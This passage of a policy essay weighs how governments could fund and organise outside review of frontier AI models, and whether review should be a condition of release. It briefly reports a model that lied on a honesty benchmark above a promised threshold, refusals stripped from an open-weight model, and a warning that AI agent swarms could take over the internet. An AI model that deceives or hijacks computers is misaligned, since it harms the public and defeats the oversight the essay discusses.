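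The EMA's small-firms office had 1,922 companies on its register in 2025. Small firms have submitted 297 applications since 2005, and 64% of their applications for human medicines from 2021 to 2025 succeeded, according to EMA (2026). These figures don't show how the firms would have done without help. Small firms reported strong satisfaction in EMA's *Outcome of SME Office survey on the implementation of the SME regulation* (2025), but satisfaction is to be expected from companies that get a 90% discount. The advice is probably the part most worth copying, because a small AI developer that knew which tests the reviewer would run could avoid paying for the wrong ones.

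So far, AI laws have mostly helped small developers by exempting them, through thresholds such as those in the FRONTIER Act. Medicines and chemicals agencies instead charge small companies a lower fee but still require them to submit the evidence. An exemption removes the review as well as the cost, and a small developer can be dangerous. For example, it could take a powerful open-weight model, remove its refusals and train it further on virology, using a tiny fraction of the computing power that any legal threshold specifies.

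Fully reviewing every small developer's models would be wasteful, since most are much weaker than frontier models. A review body could instead run a short set of tests, free to the developer, on any model that seemed unusually capable in biology or hacking, and pay for a full review if the results were worrying. This would cost little, but the body would need the power to call in models below the review threshold.

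Free testing platforms, such as AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, already make some testing cheaper. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used both in its first joint test. But the platforms do not provide the experts, such as virologists, or the classified knowledge that some tests need.

The EU AI Act also requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI products under an authority's supervision. Small firms generally have free access and priority. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but must still compensate anyone it harms. Sandboxes seem most useful to a company that is unsure how the law applies to its product, such as software for reading X-rays. To supervise a frontier model, an authority would also need facilities that could contain it, which few national authorities have.

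### Academic and non-profit reviewers

To examine a model, outside researchers need access to it, enough computing power, and some assurance that the developer won't sue them or close their accounts, and few have all three.

Company access schemes are limited. OpenAI's programme, for instance, has offered up to $1,000 in credits to researchers it selects. That pays for a useful small study of a model already on sale, but even a basic review of a frontier model costs at least $300,000 and requires versions of the model that the public cannot use.

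Governments have been more generous with computing power. The US National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in 2024, supplied computing time, data and other help to about 400 research teams in its first year and a half. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which academics can apply to use, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. A frontier company's largest data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips, but testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. The bigger problem is that researchers can run a model on a public supercomputer only if they have its weights. This lets them study open-weight models after release, but doesn't give them access to closed ones.

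The best legal precedent for access is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants internal data on a risk to society applies to a national regulator. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who funds the work and can keep the data secure. It then orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

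The regulator, rather than the company, therefore decides who is qualified. A separate part of the article gives researchers access to data that is already public, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. An AI version could use the same vetting procedure, but it would have to be much faster. If officials have a model for 30 days at most, lengthy checks on researchers' funding would leave too little time for the review. The review body could keep a list of researchers it had already vetted and call on them when a model arrived.

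Independent researchers who test AI models have limited legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy may not cover someone testing a chatbot for bias. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to create an exemption for AI testing, partly because the obstacles came mainly from companies' terms of service and account bans rather than from copyright law. The same year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts, and more than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

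A promise like this would require little of a developer, and a legislature could reasonably make it compulsory. But a criminal trying to get weapon instructions out of a model looks much like a researcher doing the same thing. The protection could be limited to people who register their work beforehand, report what they find to the developer and don't publish anything that would help an attacker. Registration would be a burden for amateurs, though, and they find some of the most useful jailbreaks.

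Britain has tried to build up an industry of outside testers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent firms were a relatively small part of that market, and the department said they faced many barriers. The government promised £11 million for new assurance methods. This could help pay for better tests, but it does not give firms the right to test unreleased models.

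### Affected communities and consumer groups

When a power company asks the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for permission to raise its prices, it can usually recover the cost of its lawyers and economists from its customers. Since the 1980s, the commission has also awarded compensation to groups that represent those customers. A group has to show that taking part would cause it significant financial hardship and that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The power company then pays the group's costs and recovers the money from customers.

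Groups can claim large sums. The CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026), a list of claims dated 3 August, includes one for $403,164 from the Green Power Institute. In January the list included a claim of almost $600,000 from another group. The law gives the commission 75 days to decide, but some claims from October 2024 were still pending in August 2026, almost 22 months later. A group without savings could close before it was paid, so the programme suits established organisations better than neighbourhood associations.

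Payments under California's separate scheme for insurance hearings are even more concentrated. One group, Consumer Watchdog, received $1,427,280.80 in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026). That was 96.78% of the total (PropertyCasualty360, 2026), and the only other recipient got $47,500. The state's insurance commissioner has proposed changes to the scheme. Perhaps few other groups have the expertise to challenge an insurer's figures, in which case a cap on payments to one group would mostly benefit insurers.

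In Canada, an Ontario law in force from 1989 to 1996 let a panel order the company or agency behind a project to fund the project's opponents before the hearing. In the biggest case, groups received roughly C$20 million to challenge a 25-year plan for the province's electricity supply. The power company withdrew the plan in 1993, mainly because it now expected demand to grow more slowly, so it is hard to say how much the groups achieved. The cost of that hearing gave industry an easy argument against the law, and the province let it expire.

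A cheaper approach is to pay for advice. At the worst US toxic-waste sites, the EPA offers a community group an initial grant of up to $50,000 to hire its own technical adviser, who explains the agency's documents and helps residents comment on them. The group normally has to contribute a fifth of the project's cost, though volunteers' time can count. It can't spend the grant on a lawsuit or on new tests, even if the adviser finds that the agency's sampling was poor.

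The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives patients' representatives a vote as full members of its committees on drug safety and on rare diseases. Patients also comment on companies' plans for trials, and a study by EMA staff of cases from 2017 to 2020 found that these comments changed the agency's advice in about one in five cases. The staff were judging their own programme, but the figure is modest enough to be believable. Patients know things that a statistician may not, such as which side effects they would put up with.

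Influence is harder to measure in the Californian hearings. The commission pays only groups that it thinks made a difference, so nearly every award is evidence of some influence. But the awards show little about groups that failed, and they can't show whether the commission's staff would have made the same points.

AI developers have paid for some public participation themselves. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help set rules for its models. That is more than many consumer groups could raise, but OpenAI remained free to ignore the results. Under the FRONTIER Act, the hearing on an emergency order is meant to protect the developer. The bill's central test is whether expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, a judgement on which the public might disagree with experts.

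A community group could do little with a secret model during a 30-day review. It would have more influence earlier, when officials decide which harms to test for and how much risk to accept. For instance, parents' groups might insist on tests with simulated teenagers. A review body could pay such groups to take part at that stage and give them an adviser allowed to read confidential results. At the EPA's rate of $50,000 per group, funding twenty groups would cost $1 million, about 1% of the annual levy discussed above.

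### States without a testing institute

Most countries cannot thoroughly assess a new medicine. The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Prequalification of health products* (2026) says that 70% of countries have weak or inadequate systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. WHO started its prequalification programme in 1987 to help the UN children's agency buy vaccines. WHO's experts assess the manufacturer's data and may test the product, and inspectors visit factories. Products that pass go on a public list, and WHO continues to monitor them. By the end of 2025 the list had more than 1,700 products.

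WHO's list matters because UN agencies and other international buyers, which spend billions of dollars a year, use it to decide what to buy. WHO is not a regulator and cannot keep a medicine off any country's market. Manufacturers in poorer countries also benefit from the list, and now make over 40% of the medicines on it.

WHO also shares its full assessment and inspection reports with national regulators, which can then approve a product without repeating the work. A similar procedure lets them use the reports of trusted foreign regulators. According to slides on that procedure, *SRA CRP WLAs Nov 2025* (2026), a country can rely on another authority's scientific assessment, factory inspections, laboratory tests and review of later changes. The product must be the same one the first authority examined, and each country still makes its own decision.

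Approval through WHO's collaborative procedures can be very fast. Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, in 12 working days in 2025, and Zimbabwe took 18, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Countries registered 198 products through these procedures that year. But WHO's prequalification programme depends heavily on donors, and its department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 after aid cuts. The programme also does not always keep to its timetable. GHTC's *WHO prequalification process scorecard*, an assessment by a coalition of health groups, reports that it met 45 of its 62 performance targets in 2023.

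The closest equivalent in AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator. Kenya is the only African member and the only member that is not rich.

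Members have tested models together, and Kenya took part in two of these exercises. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, and its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another on whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud and hacking. The language tests included Kiswahili. They are a good example of what a smaller member can add, because a tester in London or Washington might never notice that a model's refusals fail in a language spoken by tens of millions of people.

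These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and permission to release a model did not depend on them. WHO publishes a list of medicines that have passed its review, but the network publishes no such list for models. In July 2026 the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, acknowledged that governments outside the network will need evaluators too. A guide to good practice helps a country that can afford to hire evaluators, but most countries would get more from reading AISI's results.

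Sharing results would require changing the terms on which testers get access. Developers show AISI unreleased models in confidence, and the American government may restrict what it shares with foreigners. A country could pass a law requiring developers that sell a model there to let its government read existing reviews, with the most dangerous details removed. Small countries could ask for this together, since a developer might ignore one of them but would be less likely to give up sales in a whole region.

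The rule that the product must be the same would be harder to apply to AI models than to medicines, because hosted models change often and may have different filters in different countries. The relying country would need to know which version the reviewer had tested and to hear about later changes. It would also inherit the first reviewer's mistakes, as European regulators did with the 737 MAX. A few local tests, particularly in local languages, would give it some protection.

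AI also lacks a buyer like the UN children's agency. Governments and aid organisations buy AI services and could agree to buy only models that an international panel had reviewed. That might influence companies selling to schools and hospitals. It would have much less effect on a developer that earns nearly all its money in rich countries, and none on one that gives its model weights away.

### Critics who depend on a grant

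Groups that accept help may become reluctant to criticise whoever provides it. In 2017 Matthew McCoy and colleagues looked at 104 of the largest American patient-advocacy organisations and found that at least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Many of those groups would probably have wanted faster approval of new drugs anyway, but a regulator can't easily tell which of their opinions come from patients and which the sponsors have encouraged.

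AI researchers face the same problem with free credits and early access. Philanthropic funding does not always avoid it. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, were also early investors in Anthropic. Readers of reports by the groups they fund should know about these investments, though they do not mean that the groups are lenient with the company.

Public money creates a different dependence, on the officials a group may need to criticise. In California, the commission that a group has been arguing with decides whether the group's contribution was substantial enough to deserve payment. An AI review body that awarded its own grants could likewise favour polite critics. A separate board could award the money for several years at a time and publish every rejected application, with its reasons. It could pay part of a group's costs in advance, so that new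 groups could afford to take part, and the rest when the work was delivered, whether or not officials agreed with it.

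## Whether review should be a condition of release

A government can fund good reviewers, and outside critics to check their work, and still let a developer release its model before the review is finished. CAISI and AISI currently work this way. If review were a condition of release, the developer would have to wait for a decision, and release could be refused. Some developers support the idea. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a release, and in September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules that include "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). Several free-market think tanks oppose such a requirement.

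### The case for making developers wait

Supporters argue that some of the harms they fear could not be undone after release. A carmaker can recall a car with bad brakes and a court can compensate the injured, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. Amodei thought binding rules premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills helped convince him that the time for such rules had come. In September he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Trent (2026) quotes this warning in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* but regards such talk as marketing for Anthropic.

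A developer that tests its own model also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money if it decides the model is safe and may lose customers to a competitor if it hesitates. Karpf points out that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI had promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Nobody has shown that this release hurt anyone, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can decide afterwards which models it covers.

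According to The Next Web, CAISI's voluntary access agreements are not contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time. A company that expects a bad result has the most reason to withdraw. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that frontier models had become too important to national security to "rely on developer discretion alone". The September accord between President Trump and six developers did not change this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

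Mandatory review may also change what a company does before the review begins. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that a regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would collect on its own, so the company runs more tests. Drug companies also make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a very profitable company wants a good reputation with the regulator when it next applies. AI developers would probably have the same incentive, since they replace their models so often.

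### Delay, incumbents and politics

David Sacks calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicts that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because it could slow progress across the economy.

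The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a patient may have no other treatment, while most customers waiting for a new model still have the previous one. A delay of a few weeks would deprive them only of the improvements. Those could still be large, particularly for people using the model to find and fix security flaws. A deadline would limit the delay if the agency had enough staff to meet it, though the EPA's experience with chemicals suggests that it might not. Reviewers might also be too cautious, as drug officials sometimes were.

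Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that licensing protects established companies. He reasons that OpenAI or Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a start-up, and that all developers would have to make their products more alike to pass. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and favour smaller ones, usually by exempting companies below a certain size. Kahn points to San Francisco, which regulates its restaurants fairly heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Restaurants are a poor comparison for an industry in which each new product can cost billions, but the exemptions are a good answer as long as they still cover smaller companies. A fixed computing threshold will bring smaller companies under the rules as computing gets cheaper, so Congress would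 need to revise it.

The fear of political misuse is harder to answer. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) notes that China's registry of algorithms began as a light requirement and became a licensing system once officials started withholding approval. An American agency might begin by asking a developer about protection against hacking, and later ask it to explain why its model's answers conflict with federal policy. The Cato Institute (2026) expects a vetting agency to punish companies that the government dislikes.

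However, Cato also concedes much of the case for a statute. It considers drug-style approval deeply flawed, but says that an established process at least has to rest on technical grounds and offers due process and some predictability. It calls the White House's informal control of releases "somehow worse than a formal licensing process", and wants Congress to create a regime limited to significant risks. Amodei would likewise restrict the power to block models to four kinds of danger. Such limits, along with the First Amendment, would make it harder to refuse a model over its political answers. The limits would do less to stop an agency from delaying its review for a company the president disliked, since the company would have to prove why the review was late.

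Companies can receive political favours as well as punishments. Tech Policy Press argues that the FDA would lose legitimacy if it could drop a review to spare drug companies inconvenience. An agency that can waive its own review could offer companies exemptions in return for something, so a good law would restrict exemptions as carefully as refusals.

### What opponents would do instead

Lyons would rely on developers' own caution and on lawsuits. He points out that no law made Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview after its own tests revealed the danger. Courts would deal with any harm that occurred, and industry standards would gradually develop from the cases.

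The handling of Mythos is a good example of a company acting responsibly, but one company's restraint is weak evidence of how others will act. Lawsuits should work fairly well for harms that are common, easy to trace and small enough for the developer to pay for, but they work badly for a catastrophe. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so it could probably survive a $10 billion judgment, but a $1 trillion loss would exceed the value of the whole company. Beyond that point, shareholders lose nothing more if the disaster is worse. It may also be impossible to prove which model an attacker used.

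A country can require approval before release and still allow lawsuits. Drug companies face both, and the Senate draft that Stan described would combine a duty of care with a power to block models.

In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas propose that developers voluntarily give CAISI any model with materially new abilities for testing two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious hacking threat, and CISA's director determined that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, CISA could use an existing emergency fund to help states, companies and others check their systems. Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could make testing compulsory under current law, including the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used to require AI testing.

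Ball and Frazier's plan is designed to give defenders time, which suits the threat of hacking well because defenders can use it to fix software. The plan would help much less against a biological threat, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in three weeks. Ball and Frazier expect companies to take part because they fear bad headlines and because cooperation is the best way to "keep a mandatory one off the table". The second reason works only if Congress might pass a mandatory law.

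Governments could also wait and act against models that turn out to be dangerous. The AI Now Institute compares the present American approach to whack-a-mole, and argues that rules before release are more predictable for both companies and regulators. One advantage of acting afterwards is that officials can see how people actually use the model. This approach is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but very poor for an open-weight model that can help someone make a pathogen.

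Lyons also objects that, because developers cannot predict all their own models' failures, a government certificate would provide "at most a false sense of security". This is a good reason not to certify a model as safe in general. But the same uncertainty affects the private testing that Lyons prefers, and a reviewer can still block a model that has demonstrated a specific danger.

### Where approval fits AI badly

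*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI, says that the FDA and FAA use approval successfully. Carpenter and Ezell are more cautious. Carpenter has spent much of his career studying the FDA, but their paper takes no position on whether approval is the best system even for medicines. It looks at the conditions that let drug approval work, and finds that frontier AI meets few of them well:

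| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI | What could improve the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | Usually a particular molecule | Fine-tuning or new tools can change the risk, and it is unclear when a changed model is a new one | Models that are harder for others to modify |
| Companies that regulators can find and question | A sponsor files the application and has staff who deal with the agency | Officials know the main developers, but other companies deploy and alter the models | A small number of large developers with compliance staff |
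| Risks that tests can measure | Many known injuries, such as liver damage, with established statistics | No established indicators of catastrophic risk | Standard tests and records of past incidents |
| Tests that outsiders can see | Companies register trials, and hospitals and statisticians take part | Developers may test privately and document it badly | Regular reporting and deeper access |
| Products that are hard to develop or sell in secret | Doctors and insurers would notice an unapproved drug | A developer may not announce a new model | Information from data centres about very large training runs |

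Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles are enforcement and measuring risk. Outsiders who attack a model to find its weaknesses can test only for dangers that someone has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the tests that American officials ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

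Approval just before release may also come too late. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval to carry out a large training run, or even to operate the data centre where it takes place.

Supervision takes many people. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and banks send regulators hundreds of figures every quarter. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to complete promised studies once a drug is on sale. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 study commitments they made for drugs approved in 2008. An AI agency that allowed a model's release on the promise of later tests should expect similar trouble.

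Some of Carpenter and Ezell's conditions seem closer to being met than when their paper appeared in 2024. A few companies build most frontier models, and several have let outsiders examine models they use internally. Measurement is still weak, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of hacking ability are better developed, so a law that made developers wait only for a few well-developed tests before release would fit the conditions much better than one that required proof of general safety.

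Carpenter and Ezell also note that drug approval took most of a century to develop from much lighter rules, and that the later reforms depended on progress in pharmacology and statistics. Governments might learn from lighter AI rules in the same way before they require approval. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a severe enough disaster could leave little chance to apply the lesson.

### If one country goes first

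Sacks argues that an American agency would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints." Kahn replies that some of China's AI rules, such as those on labelling, are already stricter than American ones. China also requires companies to seek approval for public chatbots, which Loesel presents as a warning to Americans. Critics cannot easily cite China both as a country without constraints and as an example of too many. But Chinese reviewers look mostly at content, so Sacks may be right that a Chinese developer would not have to wait for a test of catastrophic risk.

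GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides some evidence on whether developers avoid places with more rules, by comparing releases there with those in the United States. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. Delays generally became less common over time, and from January to May 2026 every publicly released model reached both places without delay. The EU's duties for new frontier models had applied since August 2025, so they evidently did not drive companies away. However, the EU's AI Office could not yet impose fines, and neither the EU nor Britain required approval before release.

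The effect of an approval law probably depends on the size of the market. The United States produces roughly 26% of the world's economic output, the EU 18% and Britain 3%. Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in August, according to Kahn. If a developer of that size earned revenue in proportion to output, it would earn about $17 billion a year in the United States, $12 billion in the EU and $2 billion in Britain. These estimates are rough, since American companies probably earn more than this at home.

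Developers would not give up any of these markets to avoid a review costing a few million dollars. But if the review took a month, they could launch everywhere else first. If Britain required approval, companies would probably launch there a month late and keep selling their older models in the meantime. British users would bear much of the burden of the delay, and an attacker abroad could still use the new model against them. The British government has been studying what the country would lose without access to frontier models, partly because of the American restrictions on Fable 5.

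An American rule would be much harder to avoid, because the United States is the largest market and most of the leading developers are based there. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still need approval to sell to Americans. The EU is large enough to make developers accept tests and paperwork, but if it made them wait, they might launch elsewhere first.

Countries do not always compete by weakening their rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once approved drugs more easily than the United States but moved towards the stricter American system. They still think common rules matter more for AI than for medicines, because harm from a model can spread across borders.

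### The price of a month's wait

Both sides are making a judgement about costs, and an invented example makes it easier to see where they differ. Review pays when:

chance of severe harm × chance that review catches it × loss > cost of delay + expected cost of wrongful refusals

Suppose review catches half of the dangerous models and delays each release by 30 days, at a cost of $20 million a day. The delay costs $600 million, and refusing safe models adds an expected $100 million, so review costs $700 million per model. If the harm would cause a $10 billion loss, review saves an expected $5 billion times the chance of harm, which exceeds its cost if that chance is above 14%. For a $1 trillion loss, the break-even chance is 0.14%.

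The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Break-even chance, $10 billion loss | Break-even chance, $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 0.14% |
| Review catches 10% of dangerous models | 70% | 0.7% |
| Wrongful refusals cost $1 billion | 32% | 0.32% |
| Delay costs $178 million a day | Review never pays | 1.1% |
| Review takes 5 days | 4% | 0.04% |

The size of the loss matters most. At $1 billion, the smallest amount of damage that the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic, the break-even chance would be 140%, so a month's wait would cost more than the damage even if it were certain to prevent it. Supporters of mandatory review mostly have far larger disasters in mind. Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. If developers released 100 frontier models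 in that time and each carried the same risk, a 10% chance would work out to about 0.1% per model, with a loss far above $1 trillion. Lyons would answer that nobody can calculate such a probability, and Hubinger's figure is certainly a guess.

The two sides also disagree about how much review would catch. The estimate should count only the dangerous models that mandatory review would catch beyond those caught by the developer's own tests and any voluntary ones. If those tests already stopped 40% of dangerous models and mandatory review raised the total to 50%, its contribution would be 10 percentage points. Supporters could reply that a company may stop voluntary tests when it dislikes the results. Catching a dangerous model prevents the full loss only if nobody else releases an equally dangerous one soon afterwards. Otherwise review only delays the danger, which still helps if defenders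 use the time.

Opponents would object most to the estimated cost of delay. The $178 million a day in the table is Anthropic's entire daily revenue in August, so the $20 million estimate depends on most customers continuing to pay for older models while they wait. Revenue also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Cato would probably also want a higher figure for wrongful refusals, to allow for refusals made for political reasons.

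Reviewers could reduce the delay by doing much of their work while only the developer's staff are using the model. If the review added no delay, the only remaining cost would be the $100 million for wrongful refusals, and the break-even chance would fall to 2% for a $10 billion loss and 0.02% for a $1 trillion loss.
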